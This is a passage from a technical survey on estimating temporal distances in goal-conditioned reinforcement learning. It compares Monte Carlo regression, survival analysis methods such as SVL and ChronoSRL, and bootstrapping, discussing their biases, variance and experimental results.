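A poor policy lengthens the labels too. In a corridor with the goal ten steps from the closed end, an agent that starts at the closed end and moves left or right at random needs 100 steps on average to reach the goal. After one step towards the goal it still needs 99 on average, and when it is one step away it needs 19. The estimate is correct for this policy, but at the start it is ten times the shortest distance, and it changes least there.

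This last error can shrink as the policy improves. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that it disappears under ideal conditions, where transitions are deterministic, the distances are exact, and the agent fully optimises its policy with the negative of the current distance as reward before measuring again. No distance then grows between rounds, and the distances stop changing only once they are the shortest possible.

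Some of these errors shorten the estimate and others lengthen it, so they can partly cancel. A plausible step count is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

### How noisy the labels are

In the geometric example, the standard deviation of a single complete arrival time is √0.98 / 0.02, or about 49.5 steps, almost as large as the mean. Even the average of 100 complete attempts has a standard error of about 5 steps.

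Stopping after 20 steps removes all the long labels, which reduces the standard deviation of the observed labels to 5.7 but makes their average too low. Averaging two complete attempts gives a mean squared error of about 1,225, whereas the squared bias of the truncated average is about 1,600 however many attempts it includes.

Using every pair of states in a trajectory helps less than using the same number of independent pairs, because pairs from one trajectory share errors. If the agent made a 30-step detour, every pair that spans the detour has a label 30 steps too long. For distant goals, the number of independent observations is closer to the number of attempts than to the number of pairs.

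### What the DDL experiments found

In the best-known test of DDL, a real robot hand with nine joints learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees in eight hours. A user guided it by choosing ten goals in the first four hours, one every 10,000 steps. The hand learned the task both from low-dimensional measurements and from camera images of 32 by 32 pixels.

DDL performed about as well as training with a hand-designed reward. It also matched VICE, which needed 20 images of the desired outcome to learn a reward. The experiment is good evidence that a learned distance can replace a hand-designed reward on a real robot. Hartikainen and colleagues did not try a bootstrapped distance on the real hand, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether regression or bootstrapping works better.

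They did try one in a simulation of the same task, where they compared four training signals. With the *cumulative* distance, the policy minimises the sum of the distances at all future steps, while with the *greedy* distance it minimises only the distance itself.

| Training signal | From low-dimensional states | From images |
|---|---|---|
| Regressed distance, cumulative | Learned the task | Learned the task |
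| Regressed distance, greedy | Failed | Failed |
| Distance learned by TD | Failed | Failed |
| −1 per step until the goal | Learned the task | Failed |

In Hartikainen and colleagues' comparison, the first and third rows differ only in how the distance was learned, so regression clearly beat their TD update, which resembled Q-learning, on this task. This result covers only one update rule on one task, and bootstrapping in general can't explain the failure, because the successful agent, DDL, trains its policy with soft actor-critic, which learns a value function by bootstrapping. Learning from a reward of −1 per step also relies on bootstrapping, and it worked from low-dimensional states.

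Regression alone wasn't enough either, since the greedy agent used a distance learned by regression and failed. Hartikainen and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the cumulative distance works better even in deterministic simulations. The comparison therefore supports learning the distance by regression and then using it as a reward for an algorithm that bootstraps.

DDL also trained simulated robots to walk and run. In place of the user, a program always picked the state furthest forward, and DDL needed 100 such choices. An earlier method, which learns a reward from people's comparisons of short clips, received 750 comparisons and still did worse on every task except a one-legged hopper. However, the earlier method used a less data-efficient learning algorithm, so the gap is not due to the learned distance alone.

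When the agent always chose the most distant known state as its goal, it travelled further than one trained with DIAYN, a method that rewards varied skills. The paper acknowledges that measuring success by distance travelled favours its own method. An agent that pursued distant states also learned to balance a double pendulum on a cart, because the states that take longest to reach are those in which the pendulum has not yet fallen.

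Mendonca and colleagues later gave DDL the same world model and policy optimiser as their own agent, LEXA. DDL never succeeded on a set of kitchen tasks, while LEXA succeeded 37.5% of the time. On the block tasks, DDL succeeded 35.4% of the time and LEXA 69.4%. They attribute DDL's poor results mainly to exploration. LEXA has a separate policy for seeking unfamiliar states, so the comparison provides little evidence about how accurate the two distances were.

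Two versions of LEXA differ in their reward. One uses temporal distance, and the other uses the similarity between the world model's internal representations of the current state and the goal. In the kitchen, the temporal-distance version scored 37.5% and the similarity version 6.0%, because matching the goal image rewards the robot mostly for putting its own arm in the right place. When a two-legged robot only had to adopt a pose, the similarity version scored 73.1% and the temporal-distance version 36.7%. When states that look like the goal are already close to it, learning a distance from scratch adds an unnecessary source of error.

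### Learning from attempts that did not arrive

*SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to goal-reaching. Medical statisticians have long faced the same truncation problem, because some patients are still alive when a study ends and leaving them out would make the average survival time too short. For these patients, the study gives a lower bound on survival time. Similarly, a censored attempt, one cut off before it reaches the goal, gives a lower bound on the number of steps it would have taken.

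Suppose the agent starts eight times at A in the chain A–B–G, and each recording stops after three steps. Four attempts reach G at step 2, two reach it at step 3, and two are still at B when the recording stops.

1. Keep all eight attempts. For six of them we know the arrival time *T*, and for the other two we know that *T* is greater than 3.
2. Estimate the *hazard* *h*(*t*), the probability of arriving at step *t* if the agent has not arrived earlier. It is 0/8 at step 1, 4/8 at step 2 and 2/4 at step 3.
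3. Multiply the probabilities of not arriving to get the *survival probability* *S*(*t*), the chance that the agent is still on its way after *t* steps. It is 1 after step 1, ½ after step 2 and ¼ after step 3.
4. Add up the survival probabilities to get the value. With a reward of −1 per step until arrival,

$$V(s,g) = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t S(t).$$

The agent takes another step exactly when it has not yet arrived, which has probability *S*(*t*). Without discounting, the sum of *S*(*t*) over all steps is the expected arrival time. The first four terms, estimated from the recordings, are 1 + 1 + ½ + ¼ = 2.75, and if the hazard remains one half, the later terms add 0.25. The total is 3, the true distance from A. Averaging only the six successful attempts would give 2⅓.

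With many states, a network has to predict the hazard for each combination of state, goal and time. It learns by maximising the likelihood of all the attempts. An attempt that arrives at step τ contributes

$$\log h(\tau) + \sum_{t<\tau}\log\big(1-h(t)\big),$$

and an attempt censored after step *c* contributes

$$\sum_{t\le c}\log\big(1-h(t)\big).$$

Each censored attempt therefore lowers the predicted hazard at every step for which it lasted.

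In the geometric example, about 33 of 100 attempts arrive within the 20-step window, and together they take roughly 330 steps. The other 67 last 20 steps each, which adds 1,340. Dividing the 33 arrivals by the total of about 1,670 steps gives a hazard of 2% per step, which implies a mean of about 50 steps. This matches the true distance, whereas the successful attempts alone average 9.8 steps.

The method assumes that the hazard stays at 2% after step 20, but the recordings contain no information about those later steps. The data would look the same if every remaining attempt got stuck forever at step 21. Discounting limits the resulting error, because later steps count for less. The method also assumes that the end of a recording is unrelated to when the agent would have arrived. A fixed time limit meets this condition, but a fall does not, because a fallen robot would be less likely to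 arrive if the recording continued than one still walking. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues leave such failures to future work.

Like any Monte Carlo method, survival analysis still estimates distances under the policy that collected the data. It performed much better than a bootstrapped value function on the longest mazes, but worse on several tasks that require combining parts of different trajectories.

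### Arriving and staying

An agent that minimises its first arrival time has no reason to slow down. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) used survival analysis to train agents that collect their own data. A simulated humanoid lunged at its target and fell over. It reached the goal in every test episode but spent almost no time there. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target hit the cube so hard that it slid past. Both agents did well on what their objective measured, so a better estimate of arrival time would not have helped.

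The proposed remedy is to count an arrival only if the agent stays at the goal for *k* consecutive steps. With *k* = 1, the simulated humanoid and the robot arm almost always left the goal area again. With *k* = 32, the probability of leaving fell to about 0.43 for the humanoid and almost to zero for the arm. On seven of 12 simulated tasks, the method clearly beat *contrastive reinforcement learning*, which learns to distinguish states that the agent reached later in a trajectory from randomly chosen ones.

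### ChronoSRL

ChronoSRL, which Bohlinger and Peters published in September 2026, combines a survival estimate with a learned temporal distance. One network turns the current state and the next actions into a point in a 64-dimensional space, and another does the same for the goal. The distance *d* between the two points should match the arrival time τ. The *time loss* trains it on goals that the agent reached:

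$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(d-\kappa\tau)\big], \qquad \kappa = -\log\gamma.$$

The function ρ squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, which reduces the influence of extreme labels. With γ = 0.999, a goal 200 steps away should have a distance of about 0.2.

The time loss alone would allow unrelated states to lie close together. The *separation loss* therefore penalises distances that are too short whenever no arrival time is available:

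$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;\kappa W-d)\big],$$

where *W* is 1,000 steps. It applies to goals that the agent did not reach and to goals from other training examples. Like the extra pairs in LEXA, some of the latter may really be close.

Bohlinger and Peters do not train the policy to minimise this distance, because the time loss uses only successful attempts. In their example, two actions both take 200 steps when they reach the goal, but one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. Both actions have the same distance, although the expected discounted waiting time is about 226 steps for the first and 587 for the second. The policy instead minimises the waiting time computed from a hazard estimate, and also receives credit for the time it is likely to spend near the goal. This credit has more weight when episodes often end early, for example because the agent falls.

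When estimating the hazard, ChronoSRL treats an unreached goal as unreached for the full 1,000 steps, even if the recording ended sooner. This is reasonable if the recording ended in a fall. If it ended at a time limit, however, the data don't show whether the goal would have been reached later, so this assumption can make the goal look harder to reach than it is.

When Bohlinger and Peters let a policy minimise the distance directly, it hardly learned. Averaged over training, it spent 17 of 1,000 steps at the goal on the humanoid task, compared with 541 for the full method. In two mazes with a four-legged "ant" robot, it spent 70 steps at the goal, compared with 682 and 801. The greedy distance also failed in the DDL experiments. But Bohlinger and Peters did not test the cumulative distance, which had worked for DDL, so their result doesn't rule out using a temporal distance as a reward.

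They compared ChronoSRL with three other self-supervised methods on seven tasks: four ant mazes, a humanoid in the open and two humanoid mazes. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, with four training runs per setting. For networks with eight layers, the percentages of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal at least once on the first five tasks were:

| Method | Ant U4-Maze | Ant Big Maze | Ant Hardest Maze | Ant U5-Maze | Humanoid |
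|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoSRL | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Survival RL | 85 | 88 | 34 | 50 | 94 |
| Contrastive with action sequences | 66 | 92 | 70 | 56 | 94 |
| Contrastive | 67 | 81 | 41 | 39 | 93 |

On the open humanoid task, the Survival RL agent lost more than 40% of each episode to falls after reaching the goal, while ChronoSRL usually kept the humanoid standing near it. In the two humanoid mazes, no method spent much time at the goal. Bohlinger and Peters attribute this to too little training, since earlier work had used 200 to 400 million steps on these mazes.

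With eight or more layers, ChronoSRL had the highest average time at the goal during training on all seven tasks. It typically needed only 30 million steps to match the best competitor's final result. At the end of training it led in every setting but one, Ant U5-Maze with 64 layers, where Survival RL spent 768 steps at the goal and ChronoSRL spent 756.

The temporal distance explains little of this advantage. When Bohlinger and Peters removed both the time loss and the separation loss, the average time at the goal fell from 682 to 647 steps in Ant Hardest Maze and from 541 to 508 on the humanoid task, and was unchanged in Ant U4-Maze. When they instead kept both losses but shuffled the arrival times among the training examples, the averages were 674 steps in Ant Hardest Maze, 505 on the humanoid task and 800 in Ant U4-Maze, so training the distance on correct arrival times hardly mattered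 in the mazes. Predicting the time near the goal was much more important for the humanoid, which averaged only 286 steps without it. Adding the two losses to another method, Survival RL, raised its average in Ant Hardest Maze from 143 to 335 steps, but on the humanoid task three of four runs with these losses learned nothing.

The learned distance ranks states well but is a poor estimate of the number of steps remaining. In Ant Hardest Maze, its rank correlation with that number was 0.93, but it overestimated the number several-fold, which Bohlinger and Peters attribute to the separation loss. The waiting time from the hazard estimate was much more accurate. Its rank correlation with the discounted waiting time the agent then experienced was 0.99, and it was typically 11% to 16% too long.

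Bohlinger and Peters also tried ChronoSRL on a realistic simulation of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. It followed a commanded forward speed with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the other self-supervised methods. A standard algorithm with a hand-designed reward did better, with an error of 0.07. When the task was to reach a position, the robot learned to walk there backwards, since arrival time doesn't depend on which way it faces. It stopped doing this after the researchers added a penalty for walking backwards.

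ChronoSRL failed on two tasks in which a robot arm has to move an object. Agents trained with either survival method spent fewer than 100 of 1,000 steps at the goal, while those trained with the contrastive methods spent several hundred. The goal in these tasks is the object's position, and the object rarely moves before the arm has learned to push it, so most relabelled goals are already satisfied at the start. Only 3% to 4% of training examples contained a positive arrival time, compared with 9% to 34% in the walking and maze tasks.

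Step counts also can't measure a trip longer than any recording. Beyond the 1,000-step window, ChronoSRL can only learn that a goal is far away. Bohlinger and Peters expect that longer tasks may require bootstrapping, which can estimate the length of a trip the agent has never completed by adding up the lengths of shorter trips.

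## Estimating distances by bootstrapping

Bootstrapping estimates the distance from a state to a goal as one step plus the estimated distance from the next state. An error at one state therefore spreads to all the states that lead to it.

### The recursion and its neural version

Take the shortest-path distance *d*\*(*s*, *g*). If the agent is already at the goal, the distance is 0. Otherwise it has to take some action *a*, which uses one step and leads to a state *s′*. From there it needs at least *d*\*(*s′*, *g*) more steps on average. Starting with *a* therefore costs 1 + 𝔼[*d*\*(*s′*, *g*)] steps, and the best first action is the one with the lowest total:

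$$d^*(s,g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = g,\\ 1 + \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[d^*(s',g)\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In a deterministic world, this is 1 plus the smallest distance from any state that the agent can reach in one step.

The agent can use this formula directly only if it knows where every action leads. Kaelbling's recursion avoids this requirement by giving each action its own distance, written *D*(*s*, *a*, *g*) here. A single recorded transition from *s* to *s′* gives a training target of 1 if *s′* is the goal, and otherwise 1 plus the smallest *D*(*s′*, *a′*, *g*) over actions *a′*.

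A neural network *D*<sub>θ</sub> can learn from these targets by regression, but the targets contain the network's own output, so each training step also moves them. Most methods therefore compute the targets with a *target network*, a copy of the network whose weights θ̄ follow the current weights θ slowly:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(D_\theta(s,a,g) - 1 - \min_{a'} D_{\bar\theta}(s',a',g)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\bar\theta + \eta\,\theta.$$

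When *s′* is the goal, 0 replaces the minimum. With the common setting η = 0.005, half of any change in the weights reaches the copy after about 140 training steps.

Software usually stores the negative of *D* as a Q-value, with a reward of −1 per step, so the shortest distance corresponds to the highest Q-value. If there are only a few actions, the program can compare them all. For continuous actions, a second network learns to output the action with the shortest distance.

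The true distance to an unreachable goal is infinite, so the estimate keeps growing by one step with every update. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach and colleagues first tried capping the estimates, but found the capped networks hard to train. They instead used a network that outputs a probability for each possible distance: 0 steps, 1 step and so on, up to a last bin for "*N* or more". Each update moves all the probability one bin further, except that whatever is in the last bin stays there. For an unreachable goal, all the probability ends up in the last bin.

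### Joining pieces of different trajectories

Suppose we have three recordings of an agent. In the first, it walks from S to a doorway W in 4 steps and then turns away. In the second, it starts elsewhere, passes through W and reaches G after 3 more steps. In the third, it wanders from S to G in 20 steps without using the doorway.

Only the third recording contains both S and G, so step-count regression puts them 20 steps apart. Bootstrapping finds that W is 3 steps from G and adds one step for each state on the way back to S, which gives 7. The minimum at S is taken over 7 and 20, so the estimate is 7. The agent has found a 7-step route from S to G, although it has never travelled that route from end to end.

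Researchers call this *stitching*. The example depends on the first two recordings passing through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that this rarely happens outside small, discrete worlds. Paths cross less often in spaces with more dimensions. They therefore distinguish *exact stitching*, where two recordings share a waypoint, from *generalised stitching*, where one recording ends near where another begins. In the second case, the network has to give similar states similar values. A network trained on whole trajectories can also do this.

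They tested both cases on a grid where an agent picks up boxes and puts them down at target positions. For exact stitching, the agent practised moving boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the grid, then was tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. For generalised stitching, some boxes were already in place during practice, but in the test the agent had to move all of them. Monte Carlo methods could also stitch. Bootstrapping did slightly better, but network size made a much larger difference. Success at exact stitching fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, and even bootstrapping could fail if the agent reached arrangements it had never seen in practice, such as boxes spread over three quarters.

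This weakens the usual argument for bootstrapping but doesn't refute it. The agents collected their own data in a deterministic world, where they could explore widely. With fixed datasets, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues found that their Monte Carlo method did worse than bootstrapped methods on several tasks that require stitching.

### How errors travel and add up

At the start of training, all the estimates are wrong except the 0 at the goal. Correct estimates spread outward from the goal by one step per pass over the data. In a corridor where every estimate starts at 0, the estimate for a state *n* steps from the goal is 1 after the first pass, 2 after the second, and so on until it reaches *n*. After 20 passes, the estimate for a goal 20 steps away is correct, but the estimates for goals 50 and 500 steps away are also 20. The estimate for an unreachable goal is 20 too, so the agent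 can't tell it from a distant one.

If updates ran backwards from the goal, one pass would be enough to spread correct distances. But training normally draws transitions at random, and the target network adds a delay. If the target network were replaced only once every 1,000 training steps, correct information about a goal 200 steps away would take 200,000 training steps to arrive.

Discounting multiplies the influence of the starting values by γ on each pass, so with γ = 0.99, 37% of it remains after 100 passes. This influence does not fade for an undiscounted distance in a deterministic corridor, so an error in the starting values persists until correct values propagate back from the goal.

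Training longer removes this error, but a network never fits its targets perfectly, and the remaining errors add up. Write *e*<sub>n</sub> for the total error of the estimate *n* steps from the goal, and ε<sub>n</sub> for the amount by which that estimate misses its own target. The target already contains the error from one step closer, so

$$e_n = e_{n-1} + \varepsilon_n = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n.$$

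If each estimate is 0.1 steps below its target, a distance of 200 steps is estimated as 180. Errors that are as often positive as negative partly cancel. If they are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 steps, their total over 200 steps has a standard deviation of only 1.4.

The miss ε<sub>n</sub> is the *TD error*, which training programs routinely report. In the first case it is 0.1 everywhere, yet the estimated distance is off by 20 steps. A small TD error shows that neighbouring estimates agree, but they can agree even if all of them are wrong.

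### Why the minimum makes distances too short

Taking the minimum of several noisy distance estimates biases the result downward even if the individual errors have no bias, because the smallest estimate is likely to be one that came out too short.

Suppose that every state offers five equally good actions, and that the five estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 steps. On average, the smallest of five such errors is 1.163 standard deviations below zero, or −0.58 steps. Each backup should lengthen the distance by 1 step, but it lengthens it by only 0.42:

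$$20 \times (1 - 0.58) \approx 8.4.$$

A goal 20 steps away is therefore estimated to be about 8.4 steps away, even though each estimate is unbiased relative to its own target. If the standard deviation were 0.86, each backup would add nothing on average, and every estimated distance would be about zero.

This idealised calculation assumes exact ties between actions, independent errors, fresh errors at every state and the same amount of noise at every distance. In a real network, the errors for different actions at one state are usually correlated, and a shared error can't make one action look better than another. With a correlation of 0.75, the shortening halves to 0.29 steps per backup, and the 20-step distance is estimated at about 14 steps.

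Ties between actions matter even more. If there are only two actions and one is 2 steps worse, an error of this size almost never changes their order, and the estimated distance is too short by less than a thousandth of a step on average. The bias is therefore largest in open spaces, where many directions are about equally good, and smallest in narrow corridors. Choosing wrongly among equally good actions in an open space does not make the path longer. The bias does harm earlier in the path, when the agent compares a route through the open space with one through a corridor and underestimates the length of the open route.

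A common remedy is *double Q-learning*, in which one network picks the action and another estimates the distance for that action. If the two networks' errors are independent, the second network's estimate for the chosen action is not systematically too short. In practice, the second network is often the target network, whose errors resemble the first one's, so the bias shrinks but does not disappear.

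### Untried actions and goals that no state matches

The minimum covers all actions, including those never tried in that state, for which the network's output is an extrapolation. Suppose the best recorded action at a state leads to the goal in 12 steps, but the network outputs 3 for an untried action. The estimated distance from that state is then 3, the estimate from the state before it is 4, and the error spreads to earlier states in the same way.

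An agent that is still collecting data will tend to try the untried action, find out where it leads and can then correct the estimate. An agent that learns *offline*, from a fixed dataset, cannot make this correction, so some offline methods restrict the minimum to actions that occur in the data. Learned models of the world have the same weakness. Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, train a model to predict where the agent will be any given number of steps later, and note that it can be inaccurate for unseen combinations of state and action. During training they therefore sometimes replace the current policy's next action with the recorded one.

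Pairs of states cause a similar problem. Thousands of stored states form millions of pairs, many of which never occur in training. For some of these pairs, the network predicts a distance that is far too short, an error Eysenbach and colleagues call a "wormhole". They trained several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and combined the predictions, since these tend to differ where the networks have no data. This was crucial when the agent navigated by camera images. Using the longest predicted distance or the average made little difference.

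In continuous spaces, the recursion has a more basic problem. It needs a state whose distance is exactly 0, but an agent whose movements are even slightly random has no chance of reaching that exact state, so every distance is infinite. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach et al.) likewise points out that with a reward of 1 at the goal, the correct Q-value is zero for every state, action and policy, so it can't guide the agent.

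Hindsight relabelling gives the recursion a nonzero value to propagate, because the transition into the relabelled goal gets the target 1. But the resulting Q-values can't be the true expected rewards, which are still zero. They can't be probability densities either, because with a reward of 1 on arrival they stay between 0 and 1, whereas a density over an interval of length ½ has to exceed 1 somewhere. *C-Learning* concludes that it is unclear what quantity this procedure estimates. The distance has a clear meaning again if every state within some radius counts as the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues had used a radius of one metre for indoor navigation.

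### The combination-lock experiment

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a task, similar to a combination lock, that shows how errors add up with distance. The states form a sequence, and the agent has two actions in each. The right one moves it to the next state, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. The agent receives an undiscounted reward of −1 per step until it reaches the last state, so the correct value of a state is minus its temporal distance to the end. The sequences had between 256 and 4,096 states.

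The design excludes most of the other sources of bias:

- The data cover every state and both actions, so nothing is untried.
- The states are discrete, so the agent can reach the goal exactly.
- Both learners use double Q-learning, and in most states the wrong action is so much worse that noise is unlikely to make it look better.

The network received each state as a short binary code, and the order of the states was random, so it couldn't use any smooth relation between a state's code and its distance.

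Park and colleagues compared two versions of DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm. One bootstraps after every step, while the other adds up the rewards from 64 recorded steps before it bootstraps, so 4,096 states require about 64 backups instead of about 4,000. Each version trained for 5 million steps with a target network.

As the sequence grew, the 1-step version's success rate fell faster than the other version's. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the 1-step version had much larger errors when measured against the true distances. Within an episode, these errors grew with the number of steps left to the end. Accumulating errors should produce this pattern.

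Park and colleagues tried larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates, but these helped 1-step learning little or not at all. The 64-step version did much better with the default network. Slow propagation is also unlikely to be the main cause of the 1-step version's poor results. At η = 0.005 the target network lags by about 200 training steps per backup, so propagating values across even 4,096 states should take less than a million of the 5 million steps, provided that the network fits its targets quickly. Park and colleagues concede that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still succeed, and they claim only that 1-step learning scales poorly with distance.

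The task favors the 64-step version in one respect, because half of that version's training segments consist of 64 correct actions in a row, which recordings of an unskilled agent would rarely contain. Each version was trained on the type of dataset that suited it, and the 1-step version did worse on the type used for the 64-step version. The experiment therefore compares the two at their best and doesn't show how well 64-step learning would work with poor data.

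Park and colleagues also tested standard offline methods on simulated robots, with up to a billion recorded transitions per task. They trained each method for 5 million steps, and the following success rates were measured after the first million. In a giant maze for a humanoid, with 10 million transitions, a contrastive method, which does not bootstrap, succeeded in 85% to 92% of attempts on the first three test goals, while two bootstrapped methods succeeded in 2% to 7%. On a puzzle in which a robot arm has to press buttons in the right combination, with a billion transitions, the bootstrapped methods succeeded in about 20% of attempts and the contrastive method in 1%. The methods differ in more than bootstrapping, but the results are consistent with bootstrapping working poorly on long tasks and helping when a solution combines familiar pieces in a new way.

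A year later, Chung and colleagues still named accumulated bias as an obstacle to offline learning on long tasks. Remedies such as longer steps and splitting a trip in the middle mostly work by reducing the number of backups between a state and its goal.

### When bootstrapping lowers the variance

Bootstrapping introduces this bias but should lower the variance, because its target contains only one random transition. However, the target also contains an estimate, which is itself noisy.

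*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) works out when the reduction occurs. In their setting, the agent learns in phases. In each phase, it draws *n* fresh samples from every state and replaces that state's estimate with the average of the *n* resulting targets.

We can apply this with *n* = 8 to the chain A–B–G, where the agent moves from B to the goal half the time and otherwise stays at B.

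1. All eight samples from A lead to B. The new estimate for A is 1 plus the old estimate for B, with all of its noise, because averaging eight copies of the same number removes nothing.
2. The samples from B lead to different places. Some reach G, where the distance is exactly 0, and the others return to B. If *f* is the fraction that return, the new estimate for B is 1 + *f* times the old one.
3. Over many phases, the variance of the estimate for B settles at 4/(3*n* − 1), or about 0.17. The estimate for A has the same variance.
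4. Averaging eight complete step counts from either state gives a variance of 2/8 = 0.25.

Bootstrapping lowers the variance here by about a third, and all of the reduction occurs at B, where the samples lead to different states. With one sample per phase, both methods have a variance of 2.

Pan and Schölkopf prove more generally that the long-run variance of the bootstrapped estimate is never higher than that of the Monte Carlo estimate with the same *n*. The two can be equal if all the samples lead to the same next state. They also show that many short updates never give a higher variance than one long update that uses the same number of samples and the same starting estimates.

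Their simulations used a loop of eight states in which each action earns a reward of plus or minus ¼ at random, so the true value is 0 everywhere. When the agent always moved to the next state, so only the rewards were random, bootstrapping had the same final error as Monte Carlo, whether each update covered 4, 16 or 64 steps. When the agent had a 25% chance of staying where it was, bootstrapping had a lower error than Monte Carlo. The random transitions made the bootstrapped estimates less noisy because the samples now led to different states.

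Each step adds exactly one to a temporal distance, so all the noise in its estimate comes from which states the agent visits. If a long corridor ends at a door that the robot sometimes fails to open, the noise in the estimate at the door carries over to every state in the corridor. Bootstrapping along the corridor can't reduce this noise, but it does reduce noise wherever paths spread out and meet again.

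In robot learning, much of the spread in step counts comes from the agent's own random actions. Pan and Schölkopf show that Direct Advantage Estimation can remove this part of the spread. The method estimates how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average and subtracts that difference from the outcome. On the loop with predictable movement, it removed almost all the spread.

The proofs assume a table with one entry per state, a fixed policy and independent samples. Pan and Schölkopf say it is unclear how far the results apply to samples drawn along a single trajectory. The proofs also don't cover taking a minimum over actions, which would turn some of the remaining noise into bias.

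### Why identical data can give different distances

Randomness in training is a second source of variance in the learned distances. Two runs on the same dataset can end with different distances because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Step-count regression uses the same labels in both runs, but in bootstrapping each run produces its own targets, so an early difference can reinforce itself. For example, if one run underestimates the distance at a doorway, all the targets behind that doorway become too short in that run only.

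More data reduces the noise in step counts, but it may not reduce this instability. On one goal of Park and colleagues' larger button puzzle, a million steps into training, a bootstrapped method called SAC+BC averaged 72% success across four runs with 10 million transitions of data, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With a billion transitions, the average was 48% and the standard deviation 39 points. At that stage of training, a hundredfold increase in data hadn't made the runs agree, though four runs are too few to show that it made the results worse, and success rates also depend on how each run trained its policy.

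Updating the target network more slowly makes the targets steadier but delays correct information. A single training run is not enough to detect the instability, even if its TD error is examined.

### A case where bootstrapping did better

Not all the evidence favours whole trajectories. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a vision-language model to watch a robot and estimate the probability that its attempt will succeed. This probability is closely related to a temporal distance. It is the average of γ^*T* with γ = 1, so it depends on whether the robot reaches the goal but not on how long it takes.

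The training data were 1,600 attempts by an existing robot policy, of which 890 succeeded. The training target is the outcome for the last frame of an attempt and a target network's prediction for the next frame for every earlier one. The Monte Carlo alternative labels every frame of a successful attempt 1 and every frame of a failed attempt 0.

If the later prediction is exact, the Monte Carlo label and the bootstrapped target both have the correct average, but the bootstrapped target has lower variance. Suppose the robot's chance of success is 50%. The Monte Carlo label is then 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25. If the next frame shifts the true chance to either 45% or 55%, the bootstrapped target has a variance of only 0.0025. This hundredfold reduction assumes an exact prediction. Pan and Schölkopf's analysis shows that a learned prediction adds its own noise.

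Wu and colleagues compared the two versions on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks:

| Measure | Bootstrapping | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions rise during expert demonstrations (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Predictions fall when the demonstrations run backwards (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Final predictions rank successes above failures (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
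| Squared error of the final prediction (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Bootstrapping was far better than Monte Carlo at tracking progress during an attempt. Both versions identified the outcome at the end, with Monte Carlo having a slightly smaller error there. In one successful attempt, the Monte Carlo predictions were high from the first frame, while the bootstrapped ones stayed lower until the robot had grasped and placed the object.

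The labels may be one reason this result differs from those on the combination lock and on the valve task, where regression worked for Hartikainen and colleagues but a TD-trained distance failed. A success label is the same for every frame of an attempt, so it contains no information about progress within that attempt, whereas a step count falls by one with every frame. Monte Carlo regression on step counts would therefore probably do much better on the first row of the table. Robometer, a reward model that learns mainly from how far along each frame is in a demonstration, scored 0.98 on that measure after fine-tuning on LIBERO, but only 0.61 on the backwards test.

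Bootstrapping is also easier here. A success probability lies between 0 and 1, so its error cannot exceed 1, while the error of a distance can grow with every step. The model estimates the success probability of the policy that collected the data, so its targets involve no minimum over actions that could make the estimates too short, and no untried actions. The attempts are also fairly short, lasting at most 480 steps in the policy training on LIBERO.

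The studies also measured different things. Park and colleagues could compare each estimate with the true distance. Wu and colleagues had no true success probabilities for the middle of an attempt, so they tested whether the predictions moved in the right direction. A bootstrapped prediction could be too low throughout and still pass that test. They also gave failed attempts that resembled successful ones a label above 0, partly because some attempts had merely run out of time. This is a sensible way to treat a censored attempt, but the model no longer estimates the exact probability of success.

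Of the rewards tested with 6,400 training attempts each, the bootstrapped model gave the highest average success rate on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points above the initial policy. On a real robot arm, two rounds of updating both the reward model and the policy raised the number of successes in 50 attempts from 32 to 42 for picking up a carrot from a moving conveyor belt, and from 30 to 43 for placing a shuttlecock. Wu and colleagues did not train a policy with the Monte Carlo version, so we don't know how much of this improvement depends on bootstrapping.

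## Reducing the errors with longer steps and the triangle inequality

A bootstrapped distance to a far-off goal depends on a long chain of estimates, each of which can add an error. To reduce these errors, researchers can make each estimate cover more steps, add the distances for two halves of a trip instead of adding one step at a time, or use a network that satisfies the triangle inequality whatever its weights are. Each choice has a drawback, and several methods give wrong distances when actions have random results.

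### Counting several steps before bootstrapping

A one-step target adds 1 to the estimate at the next state. A *multi-step target* counts *n* recorded steps and only then uses an estimate:

$$D(s_t,a_t,g) \leftarrow \begin{cases} k & \text{if the recording reaches } g \text{ after } k \le n \text{ steps,}\\ n + \min_{a'} D_{\bar\theta}(s_{t+n},a',g) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With *n* = 1 this is the ordinary update. With *n* as long as the recording, it becomes step-count regression for every goal the recording reaches. For a 1,000-step task, the choice of *n* has this effect:

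| *n* | Bootstrapped links | Total error if every link comes out 0.1 steps too short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 steps |
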